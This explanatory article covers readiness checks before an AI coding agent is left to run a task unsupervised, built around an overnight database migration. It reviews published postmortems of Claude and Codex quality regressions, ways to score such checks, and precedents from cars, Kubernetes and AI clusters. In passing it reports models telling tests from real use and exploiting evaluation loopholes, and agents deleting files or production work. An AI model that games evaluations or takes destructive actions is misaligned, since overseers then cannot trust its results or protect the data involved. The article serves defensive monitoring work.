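# Readiness checks before an AI system is granted autonomous control of a task

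## What a readiness check is

A readiness check is the last test before an AI agent takes over a task. People use it to decide whether that agent, in its present condition, may do the work without a person approving each step. That permission begins at the handover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans, carry out tasks with several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

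Suppose the engineers at an online shop are about to leave a coding agent alone with write access to the live order database. It is eleven in the evening, and by seven the agent should have moved every order record into a new format, tested the result and switched the shop over. Nobody will be awake to review its commands, and mistakes can be hard to undo. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which the agent had access to the production server and months of work disappeared.

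Before the engineers log off, they need to check the agent's competence, condition and situation. Competence is whether this kind of agent can do this kind of migration at all. Condition is whether the copy running tonight works as well as the tested version. Situation is whether the database password, the backup and the test server are in place. The agent is ready if all three are good enough for tonight's job.

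An agent is in a degraded state when it performs worse than the version that evaluators tested, whatever the cause. The comparison is with the agent's own earlier performance, so it doesn't settle whether the agent can do a given task. A strong agent that has lost a tenth of its ability is degraded but may still be ready to rename some files, while a weak model can run exactly as it did in testing and still be unable to complete a migration.

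### The parts of an agent

The agent is built around a language model. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular text. Quantisation means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but sometimes reduces quality. The context is the text the model has to work from at a given moment, including instructions, earlier messages, files and the output of commands. Every model has a context window, which is the limit on how much context it can take in.

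The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and settings, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds back the results. Long sessions eventually outgrow the context window, and many harnesses then perform compaction, which replaces the session history with a summary so that work can continue. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares a harness without compaction, in which an attempt ends when the history gets too long, with two that compact automatically: OpenCode and Claude Code, the coding product of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together.

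### Why a benchmark score settles only competence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real programming problems, with automatic tests to check whether the agent has solved each one. A high score is decent evidence that a given kind of agent can do that kind of work, but not that it can do it reliably. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and an overnight job may need many consecutive successes.

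The score also measures one model in one harness in one environment. How much the harness contributes is disputed. On SWE-bench Pro, a related set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the weights fixed and changed only how the harness shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work. With a tight context window, the number of tasks solved completely rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

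The counter-evidence is substantial. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also reran agents with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same agent.

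These results conflict less than they seem to. Both large comparisons used working harnesses, and the choice among those seems to matter little on average. Several of the biggest gaps arise when a harness suits the model badly or is poorly connected to the benchmark. In an earlier study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 73.4% when it was fully connected to the benchmark, but only 19.1% through a minimal connection. In Liu and Han's own runs, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, whose responses hit a length limit that OpenCode does not work around. OpenCode's 14-point lead over a rival with another model has no such clear explanation. Readiness checks exist to find faults like a bad fit or a poor connection, and an average over working harnesses is a poor guide to them.

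A benchmark score from last month also doesn't establish an agent's current condition. Liu and Han cite a count showing that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, so the agent in use may differ from the one in the published results. Retesting helps, but scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points with nothing changed. A three-point drop could therefore be due to a degraded state or to chance alone.

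Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. Capability evaluations measure competence using tasks the agent still struggles with. Regression evaluations use tasks it used to pass, so the pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop suggests that something has broken. A task can move from the first set to the second as agents improve. Regression tests are well suited to checking an agent's condition, but leaderboards consist mostly of capability tests.

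A benchmark score is no evidence that an AI system will have the tools, data and permissions it needs for a real task, because the benchmark supplies its own. In real work, these are often missing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Even evaluators, who control the environment, have trouble with it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems in one evaluation because of infrastructure problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a mismatch between the agent's and the grader's copies of a program spoiled 13 attempts.

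Missing access tends to produce an error message. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) worry more about agents that keep producing output after a data source has gone stale or a permission has been narrowed. They describe the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff had built an agent for sensitive work and nobody could say how they would find out if it stopped working correctly. They propose a "readiness contract", a list of minimum conditions such as reachable sources, working tools and correctly formatted output. The contract also allows the verdict "unknown" when nobody can inspect the relevant setting. Levy and Berger tested the scheme on only six scenarios, all of their own making, so it isn't yet clear how often it misses faults. The "unknown" verdict still seems right, because an engineer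 who can't check whether a backup is current doesn't know that it is.

### Who runs the check, and against what

Evidence about readiness comes from the agent's own software, from an outside party or from the model's own answers.

A self-diagnostic is a check that the agent's software runs against a fixed expected result, without relying on the model's judgment. Before a database migration, for example, the software might read one test record and compare its fields with a stored list. It might also compare the model's version number with the one in the test report.

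An external probe is a test that a separate party sends to the agent or model and then scores. The shop's monitoring service could give the agent a small migration with a known correct outcome, or rerun a set of old tasks and compare the pass rate with the earlier one. The party should be separate because a fault in the agent's software can also disable the checks inside that software. But Levy and Berger point out that an outside auditor built on a language model can suffer the same drift and tool failures it is meant to detect.

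A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its condition or prospects, such as "Is anything impairing your work?" or "How likely are you to finish this migration?" If the answer is a probability that the model will complete a named task, it is a success forecast. When engineers receive a self-report, they have no expected answer to compare it with. They can only judge self-reports by their record, by comparing past forecasts with what happened, or past reports of trouble with faults known to be present.

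The type of check can depend more on the wording of the question than on who sends it. If the harness gives the model a fixed sum and compares the answer with the stored result, the check is a self-diagnostic, even though the model produced the answer. If the monitoring service sends and scores the same sum, the check is an external probe. If either asks the model whether its arithmetic is working correctly, the answer is a self-report.

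### Before release, at handover, at each action

Pre-release evaluation happens earlier than a readiness check and concerns a model or product in general. It has become less dependable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Tests for a particular workplace are closer to the engineers' problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends a full rehearsal in a copy of the production environment and deciding beforehand which of the agent's choices a person must review.

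In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test an agent together with its human reviewers. On 750 clinical-audit cases, two agents scored 72.8% and 72.5% when working alone. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The agents therefore differed much more in how much work they could do unsupervised than in their benchmark scores. These results apply to the configuration the researchers tested, so the handover check needs to establish whether the copy taking over the task matches it.

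Approval of individual actions comes after a readiness check, once work has begun. Anthropic's Claude Code long relied on users for this, and they approved 97% of requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. That is a strong case for the classifier, but it is designed to stop dangerous commands, and a degraded agent could copy the wrong column into the new order table through commands that each look harmless. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that a task is completed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

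Robotics researchers have made similar distinctions. *Can you do this?* (2020) separates a robot's self-assessment before, during and after a task, because each has a different use. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) adds that an assessment made before the start predicts performance poorly once the environment or task changes, so a pass is evidence about readiness at the time of the check.

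The handover can also be partial. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images in disasters, treats autonomy as a design choice and sets out the evidence required for each level. It argues that current evidence in that field supports only the lowest two levels, where the agent looks things up or drafts maps for an analyst to edit. The shop's engineers could likewise let the agent prepare the migration overnight and make the final switch themselves in the morning.

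### How to score a check

A check can fail by missing a degraded agent or by stopping a sound one. The hit rate is the share of degraded agents that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound agents that it flags. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 handovers, with 50 degraded agents and 950 sound ones.

| Check | Degraded agents flagged | Sound agents flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
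|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Warns at random, half the time | 25 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Sensitive check | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Quiet check | 15 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 30% | 2% | 0.64 |

A check that always warns has a perfect hit rate but is worthless. If 5% of agents are degraded, the chance that a given agent is degraded is still 5% after the warning, and engineers who obey the check never hand over control. Self-reports can have the same problem. A model that answers "something is wrong" whenever it is asked will seem able to detect its own degradation in an experiment that contains only degraded cases. Experimenters can tell that it always gives this answer only if they also include sound cases.

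Even the sensitive check's warnings are mostly wrong, since 95 of the 135 concern sound agents. Degraded agents are rare in this example, so a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a needless delay is compared with a ruined database.

Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the level at which to act. A lower threshold catches more degraded agents and stops more sound ones. AUROC summarises the check across all thresholds. It is the chance that the check gives a random degraded case a higher score than a random sound one, with ties counting as half, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* uses the same measure for breast cancer, with malignant and benign cases in place of degraded and sound ones. For a plain yes-or-no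 check the formula is short:

AUROC = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

The sensitive check therefore gets (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

Success forecasts should also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual success rates. A well-calibrated model completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 tasks. If it forecast 70% for every task, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures. If it instead forecast 95% for each of the 70 successes and 90% for each of the 30 failures, its AUROC is 1, but its calibration is very poor because every task with a 90% forecast failed. An operator with enough past records could still use the second set of forecasts by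 refusing any task below 95%, whereas no threshold would separate successes from failures in the first set.

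## How deployed AI agents have lost performance

Anthropic and OpenAI have both investigated complaints that their coding products got worse after release, and have published findings on three episodes between August 2025 and April 2026. Neither company traced the problems to a change in a model's weights. In each episode, users complained before the company's own tests detected a problem.

### Claude, August to September 2025

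Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality from all of them. In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and started investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent. It eventually found three overlapping bugs, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

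The longest-lasting bug was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers the company was preparing for a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), where the model gave worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September.

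This bug affected some customers much more than others. The share of requests sent to the wrong kind of server peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. If the software had instead picked a server afresh each time, an agent making 200 requests at the 0.8% rate would have had about an 80% chance of at least one bad response, usually followed by a good one. With sticky routing, fewer sessions were affected, but those that were got a long run of bad responses.

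On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September and the larger models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August. The Opus dates are consistent with an earlier Anthropic notice, recorded by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), of serving bugs that lasted 56.5 hours on those two models.

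The remaining bug was in the software that chooses the next token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Anthropic's software keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999, then draws one of them at random. Ranking the tokens exactly takes time because a model is spread across dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a faster approximate ranking, accepting mistakes among the least likely tokens.

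In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps that needed to identify the same top token could then identify different ones, and the top token was dropped from the candidates. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, unaware that it had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method used to rank tokens. With some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the ranking was completely wrong. If the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 95% but the bracket is missing from the candidates, the software has to choose another token, and the code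 breaks however good the model is.

Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and undid the change there on 4 September. After user reports suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, engineers undid the change there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

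Anthropic didn't catch any of the three bugs with its benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, or by releasing changes to a small group first. One reason, according to a passage Willison quotes, is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An agent that writes a syntax error can run the code, read the error message and correct the line, and then pass a test that scores only the finished program. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers.

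InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Hearn noted that there seemed to be no unit tests, which compare the output of one small piece of software with a known answer, and objected that Anthropic's remedy was mainly more evaluations. The criticism seems fair, since a test could have compared the faulty code's ranking with an exact one. But the code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so the test would have had to run on TPUs with a batch size that triggered the bug. Anthropic has since switched to exact ranking, which is slightly less efficient. It also added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

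An operator who relied on public notices would have learned of the routing error late. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gave the error's dates on 9 September, five weeks after it began and five days after it was fixed.

### Codex, September to October 2025

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's staff saw no immediate sign of a problem in their own use or in the main product figures. In late October, the company set up a small group of engineers who spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small causes, along with changes in how people used the product, but no single large cause.

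To make the problem easier to study, everyone at OpenAI first switched to the setup that customers had. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn on particular pieces of code, and began removing 80 more. A new feedback command let them trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

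Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The team also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan, and the results gave some support to the finding about older hardware. User retention is a crude measure of answer quality, and Tibo gives no figure for the difference in performance, but OpenAI took the machines out of service.

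The finding most relevant to long tasks, confirmed by evaluations, was that Codex performed worse as the number of compactions in a session rose. A growing share of sessions used compaction. After several compactions, Codex could end up working from a summary of a summary. OpenAI changed the software to avoid this and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Compaction was an intentional feature, so an agent could get worse over a long session even if nothing had broken.

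The sampling bug was much rarer, affecting under 0.25% of sessions, according to OpenAI. Codex uses constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that the output follows a required format. A mistake in the implementation led the model to produce unusual sequences, and it sometimes changed language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean.

Some reports concerned how the agent used its tools. Codex edits files by writing a patch, a description of the lines to change. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, so an interruption between the two steps would leave the user without the file. The model also retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits. Users were connecting more tools through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside software, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups.

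In the investigation, engineers reran evaluations on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, on two months of prompt changes and with web search enabled, but none of these explained a decline. They also reviewed more than 100 code changes in the interface between Codex and the model and compared the raw tokens that reached the model over several months. The only difference they found was two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which did not affect performance.

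It is therefore hard to say how long this episode lasted or how much performance users lost. Some of the decline may have come from longer chains of compaction and more complicated setups. The agent would still be degraded in that case, but looking for a recent bad update wouldn't reveal it.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic's next investigation was about the harness. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model directly, so testing the model through the API in those weeks would not have revealed the faults.

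On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting. It explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

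The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session history, so the model can see why it made each edit. The servers also keep a temporary copy of the recent history, called the cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the server must then process the whole history again. To save users money, Anthropic's engineers decided to clear old reasoning once, when a session resumed after such a break. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

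If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The agent kept issuing commands with less and less record of why it had chosen them, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

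On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so a new instruction limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations each time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

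The blogger arknill searched Claude Code's 3,285-line public changelog for the three changes and found the lower reasoning effort, but not the start or end of the other two. Reading the release notes before a handover would therefore have revealed only the change that Anthropic had already announced inside the program. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who found it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmark results from the old one. Other users complained that Claude Code passed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which only a detailed log would show. Anthropic's account doesn't address that complaint.

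### Why reviews, tests and internal use missed the faults

Several of these faults were hard to detect from averages. Even if every Sonnet 4 request misrouted in mid-August had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. A benchmark of 500 sessions would have included, on average, one or two with the Codex sampling bug. Even the 3% drop from the brevity instruction is within the chance variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

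Staff also often used a different product from their customers. Many people at Anthropic ran test versions of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal trial of message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tried public versions. In response, OpenAI moved all its staff towards the customers' setup in the first days of its Codex investigation. Anthropic promised to do the same for a larger share of its employees after its own investigation ended.

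The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and automated tests usually start a fresh session and run it without a break. Anthropic calls such idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) often left sessions for an hour or a day before returning, and had 11 such sessions open when he read Anthropic's account. A condition that is rare in tests can be common in use.

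Both human and automated code reviewers missed the bug, which arose from the interaction of Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended thinking. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single retrospective trial on a known bug, so it suggests that wider context helps a strong reviewer but doesn't show how often.

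User reports showed that something was wrong, but they were slow to show the cause. In both Claude episodes, separate faults affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation. When negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Reports also depend on someone watching, and the online shop's engineers will be asleep. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use, where a person can correct course, and saw a greater risk in automated work.

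Outright failures are much easier to notice. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) concerns requests that returned errors on 27 November 2026 and, despite its title, had nothing to do with answer quality. The company posted its first notice at 10:34 and reported a fix at 10:40. No postmortem of lost answer quality comparable to the earlier three seems to have appeared in the second half of 2026, which may reflect better testing or less disclosure.

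### Where faults arise and when they appear

Some faults are already present before the shop's engineers hand over the migration at eleven. There may be a fault in the harness's effort setting or system prompt, or in the model weights the server has loaded, or the database password may not work. A check can in principle catch all of these, although the provider may not let customers inspect every setting.

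Serving faults are less predictable. They may affect only some requests, and a provider can introduce one at any time. Sticky routing can also hide a fault from a test, because a test question in a new session may reach a working server while the agent's session stays on a faulty one.

Most context faults develop during the work, so passing a check at eleven can't rule them out. A fresh session, for example, has no compacted history yet. But the reasoning bug could have been present at handover if the engineers had prepared the agent in the afternoon, gone to dinner and resumed the same session at eleven. A test in a new session would have missed it.

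The table groups the faults by where they occur. It includes quantisation because whoever hosts a model can choose to quantise it, though quantisation played no known part in the three episodes. The missing passwords and stale data come from the cases described earlier under the agent's situation.

| Location | Fault | Where it occurred | When it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Quantisation that lowers quality | Not in these episodes | At handover, for as long as the host uses those weights |
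| Weights and precision | Steps of one calculation run at different precision and disagree | Claude, from December 2024 | At handover, but visible only in some requests |
| Serving hardware and software | Requests go to the wrong kind of server | Claude, 2025 | At handover or later; tends to persist within a session |
| Serving hardware and software | Server misconfiguration, compiler fault or sampling bug leads to wrong tokens | Claude and Codex, 2025 | At handover or later; intermittent |
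| Serving hardware and software | Older machines perform slightly worse | Codex, 2025 | Whenever a request reaches such a machine |
| Harness settings | Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code, 2026 | At handover |
| Harness settings | System prompt instruction that reduces quality | Claude Code, 2026 | At handover |
| Harness settings | Subtasks go to a weaker model | Claude Code, 2026, according to users | Setting present at handover; effect begins when the agent delegates |
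| Context | Harness discards earlier reasoning | Claude Code, 2026 | Later, after an idle hour; at handover only in a session that has already been idle |
| Context | Repeated compaction loses information | Codex, 2025 | Later, and worse with each compaction |
| Tools | Missing password or permission, or stale data | Workplace agents | Often at handover; access can also expire and data can go stale later |
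| Tools | Too many connected tools | Codex, 2025 | At handover |
| Tools | Agent deletes a file and fails to re-create it, or keeps extending time limits | Codex, 2025 | Later, after a patch or command fails |

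## Checks an agent's own software runs at start-up

A self-diagnostic needs a fixed input, a stored expected result, a comparison, and a rule that stops the agent from starting if the actual result differs from the expected one. *EBSDmagus* (2026), a program that prepares electron-diffraction simulations for a shared supercomputer, works this way. For every settings file it writes, it stores a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes when the contents change. It computes the checksums again just before submitting the jobs. Its developers tested this by changing one beam energy from 20 to 25 keV after preparation. The program found the altered file and blocked the jobs, although every other check still passed.

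The comparison shows only that the file differs from the stored version. If 20 keV had been the typing error and 25 keV the intended value, the unaltered file would still have passed.

Blocking is only useful if someone can then repair the fault. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which concerns agents for scientific research, reports on a system that used to stop a run whenever a quality check failed. Its 324 transcripts contained 87 sequences of failed checks. The agents later corrected 11 of them, and the other 76 never passed. The transcripts all come from one team's projects, and those checks ran after each stage of work, when the damage was already done, whereas a block before the start spoils no work. Still, the online shop's engineers should run their checks at nine, while they have time to fix a failure, and again at eleven.

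### Precedents in cars, servers and AI clusters

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out when a car's automated lane keeping system may take over steering and speed. The driver must switch the system on deliberately, and it may become active only after "positive confirmation of system self-check". The driver must also be available and wearing a seat belt, the data recorder must work, and the road and weather must be suitable. The system is off by default after each engine start, so it must pass these checks again before it takes over.

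In the regulation's example of such a check, the sensors must have detected at least one object since the car started, at or beyond the range the manufacturer declared, which is at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h. This tests what the sensors can do, so a dirty sensor could fail the check even with the right software installed. The self-check continues during the drive, and if one of the conditions is no longer met, the system must normally ask the driver to take over. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

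Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, checks separately whether a program is alive and whether it is ready for requests. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, Kubernetes restarts a program that fails a liveness probe. When a program fails a readiness probe, Kubernetes leaves it running but stops sending it new requests. If the shop's website can't reach its database, the website program is alive but not ready, and restarting it won't repair the database. The documentation therefore suggests that a readiness probe also test each service the program depends on. The degraded agents in the Claude and Codex episodes would mostly have passed a liveness probe because they kept answering.

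Some of the Kubernetes defaults would be dangerous at a handover. Kubernetes counts a probe that nobody has defined as a success. A web probe checks only the status code, not the text returned, and it also passes if the server redirects it to a different host. These defaults help keep websites running, but Levy and Berger's "unknown" verdict is the better model for an overnight migration.

Operators of AI clusters check their hardware before a job because one faulty machine can stop a job that runs on thousands. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a new type of chip, many training jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before computation had begun. Its scheduler now assigns only machines that have passed validation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a small program that multiplies two matrices before each job. The scheduler moves the job elsewhere if the program fails. The *Beam Model Technical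 Report* (2026) describes testing every repaired machine for 2 to 2.5 hours.

Silent data corruption is harder to find because the hardware returns a wrong result without an error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud provider's known-answer test for it. The machine runs a small training job, and the provider compares the output with precomputed values. Working machines reproduce those values exactly in this test, so any difference indicates a fault.

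The researchers studied 15 machines that had failed the provider's tests because of silent corruption. Three of them produced no wrong values in one training set-up, but all 15 deviated from the correct result in another, some only slightly. Errors also came in bursts, and some machines passed their early tests and began to fail only after use in training. A known-answer test can therefore miss a fault if its workload differs from the job's or if it runs at the wrong moment.

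### The checklist for an AI agent

The shop's harness could first check that the model's version, the reasoning effort and the model assigned to subtasks match the values in the test report. It has to read the values in effect, because a settings file may not contain them. For example, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the settings file of a user who had never set the effort would not have changed.

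The model can also change after the check. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends switching to another model when the usual one is unavailable and telling users if quality drops. Nobody at the shop will be awake to read that message, so the harness should stop instead of continuing with a weaker model.

The harness next checks the agent's instructions for changes by computing a hash, a kind of checksum, of the complete text it is about to send, including the vendor's system prompt and the tool descriptions. Popular harnesses change often, so if the software updates itself, this check will raise many alarms and engineers may get used to dismissing them. They can avoid this by keeping the harness at the version they tested.

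The harness then connects to the live database, the backup store and the test server, and confirms that the agent's login has the permissions the job needs. It should also confirm that the login lacks dangerous permissions the job doesn't need, such as permission to delete backups. The check should include the password's expiry time, because a password that works at start-up may expire during the job. AWS recommends giving every agent a health-check address that reports whether the services the agent depends on are available.

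Connecting to a tool doesn't guarantee that it works. To test this harmlessly, the harness writes a random value to a scratch table, reads it back, checks that the two match and deletes the record. It can test file editing in the same way with a scratch file. Restoring one old order to the test server is much better evidence that the backup works than finding a backup file of the right size.

Memory and session history need different checks in new and resumed sessions. A new session should contain the approved memory files and nothing left over from another job. In a resumed session, the harness can count messages, blocks of earlier reasoning and compactions, and compare the counts with its log. It should count them in the request it is about to send, because the software could drop part of the saved history before it reaches the model.

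The last check is a known-answer computation. In the part that needs no model, the migration script converts ten old orders and the harness compares the output with ten stored results. The model is harder to test this way because two sound answers can differ in wording, whereas the cloud provider's hardware test depends on exact repetition. The harness can instead give the model a problem with one short answer, such as the total of twelve order amounts, and compare only the number. A correct answer is weak evidence of full ability, because a problem that a sound model always solves is often easy enough for a degraded one. Harder problems require the statistical tests that outside parties run.

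A harness also needs a rule for checks it couldn't run. *Cnuas* (2026), an emulator of data-centre hardware, records them as skipped rather than passed. In one set of 70 tests, 45 passed and 25 were skipped. A report of "no failures" would have been accurate but would have omitted that more than a third of the tests never ran.

### What fixed rules can establish

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well fixed rules find faulty actions before an agent carries them out. The test set contained 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions for operating a computer) for 482 programs. The rules checked whether the command was well formed, whether the program existed, and whether the program's help text listed the chosen options. These checks run before every action, but a harness could apply the same rules at start-up to the commands the agent is likely to need.

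Together the rules caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The rules on form and existence caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm involved a real option that the software had failed to extract from the help text. Leaving one ambiguous style of option unchecked cut the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. A check typically took under three milliseconds.

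The hit rates are less impressive than they look. The figure of half reflects the mix of invalid commands Althoubi chose, since half of them were malformed or named a nonexistent program. The test set and the rules also relied on the same standard tools. For example, the shell's parser both confirmed that a command was malformed and served as the rule for catching it. The false-alarm rates are better evidence, because the valid commands came from a collection written by people. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 file edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the share of a real model's mistakes that the rules would catch remains unknown.

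The results on file edits are more convincing, since Althoubi specified the correct final file before any software applied the edit. When an edit gave its location by line number and the text had shifted by one line, the software damaged 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the surrounding code exactly never silently changed the wrong place. They often failed to apply, but the agent received an error and could try again. That is usually much safer, although Codex sometimes deleted a file after a failed patch. A database migration has the same weakness as an edit located by line number if it refers to "the fourth column" instead of naming the column and checking its type.

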